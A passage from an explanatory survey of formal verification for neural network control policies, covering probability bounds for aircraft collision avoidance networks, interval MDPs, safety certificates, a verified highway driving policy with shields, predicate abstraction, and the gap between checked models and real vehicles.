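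The model advances in one-second steps. The other aircraft does nothing to avoid a collision. It accelerates upwards at an eighth of gravity, downwards at the same rate, or not at all, each with probability one third. The aircraft receiving advisories responds a second late because it follows the previous advisory at each step. After an advisory to climb, it accelerates upwards at a third of gravity with probability 0.5, upwards at half of gravity with probability 0.3, or downwards at a third of gravity with probability 0.2. Katz and colleagues included the last case to represent pilots who react wrongly, and they call the model conservative.

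The model understates the risk of prolonged pilot error because it draws a new response independently every second. The probability that a pilot accelerates the wrong way for ten seconds in a row is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. Real mistakes can last longer. Before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, the crew of one aircraft followed an instruction from air traffic control that contradicted their collision avoidance system. To represent such a crew, the state would need another variable that records whether the pilots are obeying the system.

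The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0605.

### Which encounters the guarantee covers

The 0.0605 is the maximum over all starting states with exactly 40 seconds left, whatever the altitudes, the climb rates and the previous advisory, as long as they are within the ranges of the model. The maximum occurs in an extreme situation. Both aircraft are diving, one's own at almost 100 feet per second and the other at about 78, and the other is about 660 feet below. For more ordinary flight, the bounds are somewhat lower:

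| Situation at 40 seconds | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any state in the model | 0.0605 |
| Both aircraft level | 0.0473 |
| Own aircraft climbing at 60 ft/s, the other level | 0.0462 |
| Both climbing at 60 ft/s | 0.0437 |

The last three figures are for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and the worst relative altitude.

The result does not cover an aircraft that the system first detects with ten seconds left, when the risk can be far higher. The risk is 1 by definition when no time is left and the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically. The property also counts a near mid-air collision only at the moment when the horizontal distance drops below 500 feet. If two aircraft are 120 feet apart vertically at that moment and 80 feet apart a second later, the calculation counts the encounter as safe. This matters little when the aircraft pass at high speed, but more when one slowly overtakes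 the other.

To see how far the bound overstates the risk, Katz and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters from each of various starting points. The bound was never below the simulated risk, and they describe it as tight because the two curves stay close together. However, they compare the curves only in graphs, without giving figures for the simulated risk. The curves fall from 1 at zero seconds to a few per cent at 40, so a gap between 4.7% and 1% would look small even though it is almost fivefold. A thousand runs are enough to tell 1% from 4.7%, so publishing the simulated risk at 40 seconds would have shown whether the bound is tight there.

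### Is a bound of 6% useful?

A natural comparison is with the risk when no system gives any advice. The model allows a rough estimate of this for two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude. If the advisory is always "clear of conflict", one's own aircraft accelerates upwards or downwards at a third of gravity with probability 0.33 each, and otherwise not at all. An acceleration with $j$ seconds left after the current one changes the final altitude by $j + \tfrac{1}{2}$ times its size. The random accelerations have a variance of about 76 for one's own aircraft and 10.8 for the other, in units of feet and seconds, so the variance of the final gap is

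$$\sigma^2 = (76 + 10.8)\sum_{j=0}^{39}\left(j+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \approx 86.8 \times 21{,}330.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is therefore about 1,360 feet. Because the bell curve is this wide, the probability of a gap below 100 feet is about $200/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or 5.9%.

The guaranteed upper bound on the risk for level flight with the networks is 4.73%, which on this estimate proves only that they remove at least about a fifth of the risk. Simulations of TCAS, the older system that large airliners must carry, suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both do. Those simulations used different assumptions about how aircraft move, so the factors aren't directly comparable. The networks may be far better than their bound, but a bound so close to the risk of doing nothing is weak evidence that they work.

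Converting the bound into a risk per flight requires knowing how often near mid-air collisions are actual collisions and how often such encounters happen. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision, which would turn 0.0605 into roughly 0.6%. Jet airliners have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. A system with a 0.6% collision risk per encounter would match that rate only if such encounters happened no more than once in about four million flight hours. Flight planning and air traffic control keep them rare, but their frequency depends on the airspace and cannot be determined by analyzing the network. Developers of real systems therefore simulate encounters drawn from statistical models of radar data, which give common situations more weight than extreme dives. They report the risk ratio, the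 probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

The method is also useful for purposes where a loose bound matters less. It calculates a value for every cell, so it can show where the networks' advice may need correcting. Early in the project, it exposed an error in how the researchers had generated the policy, which they say might otherwise have been easy to overlook. They also ran ordinary model checking on the table that the networks imitate, using the same aircraft model, and got slightly lower risks than the networks' bounds. The table's risks are estimates, because the researchers had to interpolate between its entries, but the comparison suggests that compressing the table into networks reduces safety only slightly.

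### What limits the size of the problem

Network verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes checks on 45 networks of 300 units each, from a related system for unmanned aircraft. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each one.

The method's main limit is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The corner test has the same weakness, since a cell has 16 corners with four inputs and about a million with twenty. Katz and colleagues therefore recommend the method for networks that receive a few physical quantities and rule it out for those that receive images. Faster verifiers would let the method handle larger networks, but they wouldn't remove the limit on inputs. The first round of splitting,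 including all its calls to the verifier, took 11 minutes of a ten-day calculation.

### Ranges of action probabilities

The aircraft networks always give the same advice in the same state. For agents that choose their actions at random, the worst-action rule is far too pessimistic. If a policy brakes with probability 0.95 and accelerates with probability 0.05, applying the rule means assuming that the car always accelerates. With finitely many states, one can average over the actions, as Gross and Spieker did, but in a region of continuous states the action probabilities differ from point to point.

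*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) solved this by calculating a range for each action's probability. This gives an interval MDP, where each transition has a minimum and maximum probability instead of a single one. To get an upper bound on the risk, the model checker uses the probabilities that give the highest risk while staying within the ranges and adding up to 1.

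Suppose that, within a region, the policy accelerates with a probability between 0.03 and 0.10 and otherwise brakes. If the risk is 0.4 after accelerating and 0.02 after braking, the worst case is

$$0.10 \times 0.4 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.058.$$

The worst-action rule would give 0.4. The 0.058 is a valid bound because the policy's real probabilities are always within the ranges, so the worst probabilities in those ranges are at least as bad as the real ones.

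The regions in this method are polyhedra (shapes with flat sides) whose sides can face only in directions chosen in advance. The simplest are rectangles, which limit each quantity separately. Octagons also have diagonal sides. For two cars on a road, a diagonal side can limit the difference between their positions, which determines whether they collide. More general shapes can use any set of directions.

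Finding the range of an action's probability takes two steps. The first uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit has a variable that is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the unit outputs zero. Once these variables are fixed, the network is a linear formula, so a solver can find the highest and lowest output for each action over the whole region.

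The second step converts these outputs into probabilities. The network does so with the softmax function,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

where $z_j$ is the output for action $j$. An action's probability is highest when its own output is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, so combining those values gives an upper bound. It may be higher than necessary, because no single state need produce all these extremes at once.

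The formula printed in the article uses 1 minus the lowest output for each of the other actions, instead of the lowest output itself, so it doesn't always give an upper bound. For example, if one action has a highest output of 0 and the only other action has a lowest output of −5, the correct bound for the first is 0.993, but the printed formula gives 0.0025. This may be only a misprint, but it's worth checking which version the program uses before relying on the published risks.

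If a range is wider than a chosen limit, the program splits the region. It samples the policy at 1,000 points and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Bacci and Parker's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used a simpler abstraction, an ordinary MDP with only rectangular regions. It covered agents that choose one action per state but sometimes fail to carry it out.

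### A ball, a car and a pendulum

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small tasks. In the first, an agent hits a ball with a paddle to stop it from coming to rest. In the second, the agent drives a car behind another that moves at a constant 28 metres per second, and it speeds up or slows down at one metre per second squared. In the third, the agent balances a pole by pushing it left or right or doing nothing. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

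The program can save time by reusing regions. If a new region lies entirely inside one it has already examined, it can use the older, larger region instead, which usually makes the bound looser. The table shows some of the results:

| Task | Shape | Widest range allowed | Reuse | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
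| Ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pole, 6 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

The upper bounds for the same car and network range from 0.62 to 0.031. All of them are valid, so the lowest is the most informative, though the true risk may be lower still. Bacci and Parker report no simulated risks for comparison. For the ball, the bound of zero means the true risk is also zero, since a risk can't be negative.

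Octagons performed better than rectangles with little or no extra computation. The most general shapes, which the researchers fitted to the policy's decision boundaries, did no better without reuse and much worse with it. The researchers suspect that these shapes grouped together large areas, which then overlapped with the unsafe region.

The numbers of steps are mostly the largest that the program could handle within three hours, and for the car this makes the result much weaker than it looks. In some of the starting states, a crash is unavoidable. For example, the car may start 3 metres behind the other and 4 metres per second faster. Even if it brakes at every step, it needs $4^2/2 = 8$ metres to match the other car's speed, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds. The 3.1% bound is possible only because the seven steps end before then.

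### Tighter bounds from the same cells

Newer research has found that interval MDPs can give needlessly loose bounds when the randomness comes from the environment. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives essentially this example. A disturbance has five equally likely strengths, and the strongest always takes the system to cell 5 or cell 6, depending on its exact starting point. The probability of reaching one of the two is therefore at least 0.2. But an interval MDP has a separate range for each cell, and both ranges begin at 0, so the worst case can give both cells a probability of 0, which is impossible in the real system.

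Their alternative keeps the probability of each disturbance fixed and lets only the landing cell vary. For each disturbance, the calculation takes the worst cell it can lead to, then adds up the results, weighted by the fixed probabilities. The formula in the aircraft study has the same form. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that, for the same cells and disturbances, the resulting bound is at least as tight as the one from an interval MDP.

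They measured the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success:

| Task | Interval MDP | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a vehicle, three dimensions | 0.497 | 0.260 |
| Heating two rooms | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Heating three rooms | 0.066 | 0.015 |
| Heating four rooms | 0.150 | 0.021 |

The advantage grew with the number of rooms. With four rooms, the interval MDP guaranteed a success probability of only 0.857 on average, while the new method guaranteed 0.975. Practically every simulated run succeeded, so even the better bound overstated the risk of failure. The new method took about seven minutes to compute, compared with one for the interval MDP. None of these controllers was a neural network, and Bacci and Parker's method still needs ranges because the policy's own probabilities vary within a region.

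### Bounds from samples and certificates

These methods all need a formula for how the system moves. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that works from a simulator instead. For each cell and action, the tool runs a small batch of simulations to see which cells come next, then a separate batch to estimate their probabilities with Clopper-Pearson intervals. It counts any probability of landing elsewhere as failure. Like D'Argenio and colleagues, it divides the permitted error probability among the intervals, so the final bound holds at a stated confidence level.

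The number of intervals then becomes the bottleneck. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces this number for systems in which chance affects each quantity independently. If each of three quantities has ten possible next cells, the method estimates 30 intervals and multiplies them to cover all 1,000 combinations. It also needs a known limit on how quickly each quantity's next value can change as the starting point changes. In the aircraft model, the random accelerations of the two aircraft are independent, but both affect their relative altitude, so the independence condition would not hold unless the state were reformulated.

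A different approach replaces the table of cell risks with a single function, called a certificate. The function assigns every state a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. On average, the number must not rise from one step to the next. If the starting state has the value 0.02, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%, because a nonnegative quantity that doesn't rise on average can climb from 0.02 to 1 in at most one run in fifty. This bound covers any number of steps, so it would have exposed the doomed starting states in the car task.

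Researchers also train neural networks to serve as certificates. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses them to derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of staying safe. A trained certificate must still be proved to meet the required conditions everywhere. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) does this by checking a grid of points and bounding how much the certificate can change between them, so the number of points again grows quickly with the number of inputs. Gracia and Lahijanian also cite evidence that certificates give looser bounds than abstractions do.

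Agents with memory are harder still to check, because their memory can consist of dozens of continuous numbers. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that over-approximation breaks down here because the regions fill up with memories that no real sequence of events could produce. They prove that an exact calculation is impractical in general, so their method samples memories the agent could plausibly have and estimates, for a given observation, how many lead to an undesired action. The estimate has a stated error and confidence, but it covers only a single decision and does not bound the risk of a whole run.

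## A highway driving policy: finding unsafe decisions and blocking them

The bounds for the aircraft networks leave some risk of a collision. In some tasks, one can prove a stronger result, that an agent never crashes as long as it obeys a certain rule, and then check whether the trained network obeys it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) did both for a neural network that drives on a simulated highway, a task set as a challenge for the ABZ 2025 conference.

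The study combines network verification with theorem proving in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It doesn't use model checking, but it is a useful comparison because it also addresses whether a trained driving agent can crash, and it handles continuous positions and speeds without dividing them into cells.

### A proved rule for following another car

The agent drives a car in a single lane behind another car and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. It makes a new decision at least once every $T$ seconds. The car in front may accelerate or brake at any moment, up to fixed limits. The agent's brakes may be weaker than the maximum, but they always reach a guaranteed minimum.

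The rule permits an action only if the car could take it for $T$ seconds, then brake at the guaranteed minimum rate, and still stop behind the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as it can from now on. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $b$ travels another $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops.

In an invented example, two cars are each 5 metres long and drive at 20 metres per second. The front car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The agent's car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 and can also accelerate at 4, and the agent chooses an action once a second. Under full braking, the front car would stop after 40 metres and the agent's car after 50. The distance between their front bumpers must be more than $50 - 40 + 5 = 15$ metres to avoid a collision if the agent brakes immediately. If the agent keeps its speed for another second, its car covers 20 metres before braking, so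 the distance must be more than 35 metres. If it accelerates for that second, its car covers 22 metres, reaches 24 metres per second and then needs 72 metres to stop, so the distance must be more than 59 metres.

| Distance between the cars | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 m | None is certain to prevent a crash |
| 15 to 35 m | Brake |
| 35 to 59 m | Brake or keep speed |
| More than 59 m | All three |

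A car that obeys the rule can still stop in time when it makes its next decision, so it always has at least one safe action. The same argument applies to every later decision, so the guarantee covers trips of any length, whereas Bacci and Parker's result for a car covered seven steps. The guarantee also holds for any values of the limits, because the proof uses symbols instead of numbers. It excludes only starting states from which a crash may already be unavoidable. KeYmaera X checks each of the study's eight proofs in less than two minutes.

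### Comparing the network with the rule

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed the comparison method, VerSAILLE, in 2024. KeYmaera X turns the rule into a formula about the car's situation and the network's outputs. A network verifier then searches for a situation in which braking would still prevent a crash but the network outputs a forbidden action. Most verifiers can't handle the squared speeds in the formula, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which can. If NCubeV finds no such situation, the car never crashes in the model. Otherwise, it can list all the regions where such situations occur.

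Prebet and colleagues first had to train a new network, because the ones supplied with the challenge did not match the challenge's written description. For those networks, "brake" meant lowering a target speed, so a car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15.

NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions in which the new network breaks the rule. This count doesn't measure how dangerous the driver is, because the regions can differ in size and the driver may never enter some of them. A forbidden action also leads to a crash only if other things go wrong. In the example above, suppose the network keeps its speed 30 metres behind the front car, which then brakes as hard as it can. The cars collide if the agent's brakes reach only the guaranteed 4, but if they reach 5, the agent's car stops with 5 metres to spare.

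### Which crashes the study counted

To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues started simulated runs from examples of the regions. They also ran separate tests from randomly sampled starts. The crash counts therefore come from very different experiments:

| Network | Starting situations | Car in front | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | From the 14,917 regions | Ordinary traffic | 538 |
| First | From the 14,917 regions | Emergency braking | 3,593 |
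| First | 1,000 sampled, all controllable | Emergency braking | 996 |
| Second | 1,000 sampled | Emergency braking | 0 |
| Second | From its own 11,059 regions | Ordinary traffic | 4,852 |
| Second | From its own 11,059 regions | Emergency braking | 8,713 |

"Controllable" means braking would still have been enough to prevent a crash. In the test with 996 crashes, the agent's own brakes also reached only the guaranteed minimum.

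The 538 crashes are the clearest evidence against the first network, because they happened in the simulator's default traffic and the car could have avoided every one by braking. The driver crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, but every run put it into an emergency with weak brakes, so 99.6% is not an estimate of its risk on a highway. Prebet and colleagues report that both networks performed flawlessly in the simulations they were trained for.

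They suggest three reasons why the first network never learned to brake in time. The simulated traffic follows a model designed to study congestion, and its cars rarely brake hard. The agent's brakes always worked at full strength in training. The practice runs also seem to have started in only a small share of the possible situations.

The researchers changed the training for the second network. Other cars began an emergency stop with probability 15% at each decision, and 80% of the practice runs began in controllable situations. They also assumed full braking power and used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, to speed up verification.

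This driver had no crash in 1,000 emergency runs, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a crash probability above about 0.3% for starts sampled in the same way. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions in 1.9 hours, and simulations from these regions led to thousands of crashes. Both results can be correct, because random sampling may hardly ever hit these regions. The second network's larger crash counts don't show that it is worse than the first, since its check covered situations with up to five cars instead of two.

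### Predicate abstraction: grouping states by conditions

Model checking can give a similar yes-or-no answer if the state consists of whole numbers. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) group together all states that meet the same simple conditions, called predicates, such as "the speed is at least 2".

Suppose a truck may carry at most two packages over a bridge. Its policy loads a package whenever the truck has fewer than two and otherwise drives. An abstraction that uses only the condition "on the bridge with more than two packages" splits the states into two groups, bad states and all others. The others include a state where the truck is waiting beside the bridge with three packages, and from there the policy would drive onto the bridge. The abstraction therefore has a transition into the bad group and can't prove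 the policy safe.

A second condition, "more than two packages", puts the waiting truck in a separate group. No transition leads to that group from the truck's starting group, because the policy never loads a third package. The bad group is now unreachable, so the policy is safe. Without the policy, the proof would fail, because the truck could load any number of packages.

For each pair of groups, a solver must check whether the first contains a state where the network picks an action that leads to the second. This requires encoding the whole network as constraints, but only for one decision at a time. Vinzent and colleagues save time by first letting whole-number variables take fractional values, so that Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks, can quickly rule out many transitions.

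They tested networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units on four tasks: Racetrack, stacking blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle and a truck crossing a bridge. In the block tasks, they proved the policies safe from every starting group. In the tile puzzle, they did so for 4,839 of 4,900 starting groups. The method was poorly suited to Racetrack, where it proved nothing until the conditions distinguished every value and each group contained only one state. Simply listing all the states a driver could reach took less than a second.

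In 2022, people still had to choose the conditions by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this step:

1. Build the abstraction with the current conditions and look for a path from a starting group to a bad one. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Look for a real run along this path. If the policy would follow it, the policy is unsafe, and the run shows how it fails.
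3. Otherwise, find the first step that goes wrong. Either the task doesn't allow it, or the network would choose a different action.
4. Add conditions that separate the states the abstraction had confused, and go back to step 1.

Given up to 12 hours per problem, the program proved 14 of 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found the same 6 unsafe policies, sometimes much faster, but never proved a policy safe. The program usually reached its limit at around 80 conditions. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues worked on fitting the conditions more closely to the policy in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023). *VESPA* (2026) cites an extension to policies made of many decision trees.

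As Mazouni and colleagues point out, the method needs the network's weights as well as a formal model, so it can't check an agent that can be run but whose weights aren't available. Its definition of safety also has a gap. If the network picks an unavailable action, the run stops, so a policy that gets stuck on its first move counts as safe.

### A possible crash and a probable crash

In their Racetrack test, Vinzent and colleagues turned off the road's slipperiness because a yes-or-no safety check would have classified every driver that moved on a slippery road as unsafe, even the best possible one.

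The car that heads for a wall with three free cells in between, and brakes at every step, shows how much this leaves out:

| Speed | Brakes always work | Brakes may fail | Brakes fail with probability 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No crash possible | Crash possible | 0.16% |
| 3 | No crash possible | Crash possible | 48.8% |

Only the last column distinguishes the careful driver from the reckless one. A proof that no crash is possible is still the strongest result available, because the crash probability is then zero however the open choices turn out. But if a crash is possible, its probability could be anything from one in a billion to 100%.

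The highway study avoids this problem by assuming that brakes may be weak but never fail completely. If they could fail completely, no rule would keep a moving car safe behind another one. A yes-or-no proof therefore suits dangers that have a firm limit, but dangers that are only rare are better described by a probability.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure from the worst starting state. To prove that the risk exceeds a limit, the program now has to collect paths to a bad state, instead of just one, until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. It then has to check that the policy can follow all of them from the same starting state. In some tests it collected more than 10,000 paths.

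Within 12 hours, the program finished on 16 of 32 problems. It took 18 seconds to show that a small network that stacks four blocks has a risk between 37% and 41%, and just over two hours to show that a larger network on the same task has a risk between 17% and 19%. This was the lowest risk in any finished result, and in ten of the 16 the policy failed with a probability of at least 95%. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method can confirm that a good policy has a low risk, such as one in a thousand.

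Vinzent and colleagues also tried five standard probabilistic model checkers, with the network written into the model. Only Storm finished any of the problems, and it finished just one, taking more than twice as long as the new program. Their comparison did not include COOL-MC, which keeps the network outside the model, but it would probably have had difficulty too, because most of these tasks have too many states to list one by one.

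### Shields

An engineer whose network fails a check can retrain it or add a shield, a component that replaces unsafe actions while the agent is running. Prebet and colleagues used the proved rule to build two shields for their first network. One replaces every forbidden action with braking. The other substitutes the permitted action that the network ranks highest, which is a less drastic change.

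In the emergency test, the unshielded network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, while neither shielded version crashed. The average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47 with either shield. The network kept its speed in 6.3% of steps with the milder shield and never did with the stricter one.

A shield can make an agent slower or more timid, but Prebet and colleagues found little sign of this. The milder shield matched the best reward in ordinary traffic too. However, they had to reduce the number of cars to get enough controllable starts, and long distances are easier to keep on an emptier road. In the example with both cars at 20 metres per second, the shield lets the car keep its speed only at distances above 35 metres. If the brakes were sure to reach 5 instead of 4, 25 metres would be enough. The cautious assumption adds 10 metres to the required distance, and in dense traffic another car might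 move into the gap and force the agent to brake again.

A shield for a slippery road has to allow some risk, because one that blocked every risky action would never let the car drive. For each action, a probabilistic shield uses an MDP to calculate the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve after taking it, and blocks the action if this probability is too high. On the icy stretch with a fast and a slow way to drive, a limit of 2% would block fast driving. The crash probability would fall from 5% to 1%, but the crossing would take about ten steps instead of one.

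A fixed limit doesn't work if every action is dangerous. The Racetrack car at (5,5) that may slide into the wall at (7,6) has a risk of at least 20% whatever it does, so a limit of 2% would block every action. The shield can instead permit every action whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest. But with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, a hundred decisions could raise the risk of the whole run by up to ten percentage points.

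Calculating the lowest possible risk also requires exploring every action in the MDP, so the shield can't reduce computation by following a single policy, as COOL-MC does. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small tasks with discrete states.

### When the model behind the shield is wrong

A shield checks actions against a model of the world, so it can permit dangerous ones if the model is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the agent's car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 4. When the front car is 36 metres ahead, the shield still lets the agent's car keep its speed. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, the agent's car needs almost 87 metres to stop, but the front car stops only 76 metres ahead of where the agent made its decision.

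Even the highway simulator did not match the model. The milder shield was meant to act only while traffic moved as the model predicts, but that condition would have switched it off in most situations, so Prebet and colleagues made it check only whether the situation was still controllable. They also had to widen its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds that the model does not allow.

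In another test, 221 simulated crashes happened even though the car braked as hard as it could. The proof had ruled out such crashes, but the simulator produced them because it calculates motion in short time steps. They disappeared with even shorter steps, although the network's own decisions still led to a crash in almost all of the same situations.

Here the error was in the simulator, but the model can also be wrong. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues warn that modelling errors in the logic behind KeYmaera X can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe. For example, a system is safe in this logic if every possible run is safe. If a mistake in the model makes all runs impossible, no run ends in a crash, and the proof succeeds for any controller.

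## From a checked model to a safety claim about a real system

The probability that a model checker calculates belongs to a model. To claim that a real vehicle is safe, an engineer has to argue from the model to the vehicle, and the argument needs five premises:

1. The property captures the harm that people want to prevent.
2. The model covers the situations that matter.
3. The probabilities in the model are right or err towards caution.
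4. The deployed agent acts as the checked one did.
5. The calculation is sound.

If all five are true, the real risk is at most about as high as the computed risk. If any is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the calculation no longer shows that it is.

### Does the property capture the harm?

Boeing is developing an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line from a camera image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) checked two properties from their industrial partner: the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the line, and the probability that it ever points more than 35 degrees away from it.

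Neither property covers other traffic. An aircraft would satisfy both even if it hit a fuel truck parked 4 metres from the line, or stopped halfway and blocked the taxiway.

Properties are easy to add once the Markov chain exists; the probability of reaching the parking stand takes one more calculation. But a property can refer only to what is in the model, so the fuel truck would need its own state variable. The list of harms should therefore come from accident records and people who work on airfields, before anyone decides which variables to include.

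### Situations the model leaves out

Suppose a model of driving on slippery stretches of road gives a crash probability of 0.001 per stretch, and the car meets two such stretches per 1,000 km. The risk from slippery stretches is then

$$\frac{2}{1000} \times 0.001 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

per kilometre, or two crashes per million kilometres. The model checker supplies only the 0.001. The frequency has to come from road and weather data, and in a region with twenty slippery stretches per 1,000 km the same car has ten times the risk.

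Now suppose that ten times per million kilometres, the car also meets a situation that nobody modelled, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer directing traffic. If it crashes in a fraction $q$ of these situations, the total is $2 + 10q$ crashes per million kilometres. Nobody knows $q$, so the unmodelled situations could add as many as ten crashes, five times the modelled risk. A more precise calculation would not prevent any crashes, and better driving on ice could prevent at most two per million kilometres.

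Even if nobody can list every situation on a public road, an engineer can put an upper bound on how often unlisted ones occur. If a fleet drives a million kilometres and meets none, the rate is below about three per million kilometres with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for crash-free runs. This works only if a person or program recognises an unmodelled situation when it happens.

The manufacturer can also narrow the claim, for instance to motorways in dry weather. The vehicle then has to detect when it leaves those conditions.

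### An image generator in front of the controller

Coverage is much harder to judge when the agent sees through a camera, because the model must also include what each situation looks like. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* by training a second neural network to produce the images.

Their controller steers a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. From an 8 by 16 pixel greyscale image, the controller estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error $\theta$. A fixed formula, $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, converts these estimates into a steering angle. The image has 128 pixel values, far too many inputs for the cell method used on the collision avoidance networks. Also, nobody can write down which pixel combinations look like a runway.

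The image generator takes four numbers, the true $p$ and $\theta$ and two extra ones, and produces a picture. The extra numbers represent everything else that changes the view, mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is and therefore whether a dash of the centreline is visible. During training, another network classified pictures as real or generated, and the generator learned to produce pictures that this network classified as real. Connecting the generator to the controller makes a single network that takes the four numbers and outputs a steering angle.

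Katz and colleagues divided the values of $p$ and $\theta$ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the lowest and highest steering angle that any generated picture could cause, and the calculation followed all the cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error stays on the runway. If the aircraft starts on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

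This yes-or-no guarantee allows for the worst generated picture at every step, so it doesn't depend on how often each picture occurs. Whether it applies to a real aircraft depends instead on how well the generated pictures cover what the camera will see. The training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway, which the aircraft travels in 40 seconds. Katz and colleagues left other weather and other times of day to future work.

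To measure coverage, they took each of the 10,000 training pictures and searched for the closest picture the generator could produce. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This suggests that the generator covers its training pictures well, but a fairer test would use pictures it had not trained on.

The network could also choose a different steering angle for a real image whose pixels closely match a generated one, and the proof covers only the generated one. Earlier research on this taxiing problem found sequences of small pixel disturbances that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway.

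The guarantee also depends on someone's judgement about which pictures are plausible. After looking at their first verification results, Katz and colleagues found that extreme values of the two extra numbers often produced pictures with odd artefacts. They cut the range of each number from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations, and there is little reason to demand safety on pictures no camera would take.

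*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still includes the joined network among its test problems. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the generator with one whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can state which range of conditions a proof covers. On taxiing pictures kept out of training, a version about the same size as the old generator had about a fifth less pixel error.

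They also ran full verification on a different task, in which a car must brake before an obstacle. Using an older generator, they determined whether each of the 10,000 starting cells was safe, while the previous method had left 38% undecided. They found that 6,536 cells were safe and that each of the other 3,464 contained a start from which the car fails. Proofs about generated pictures have become much more complete. But Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators only on simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects a generator to the camera it replaces.

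### An error table instead of a camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the pictures from the model altogether. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions and counted how often it misread each one. Their model has five classes of position and three of heading. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Pictures | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
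| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain. At each step, the model draws a position reading and a heading reading from the tables, a simple controller picks an action, and the aircraft moves to its next class. If $\alpha(s)(y)$ is the probability of reading $y$ in state $s$, and $f(s,y)$ is the state that follows, then

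$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y:\, f(s,y)=s'} \alpha(s)(y).$$

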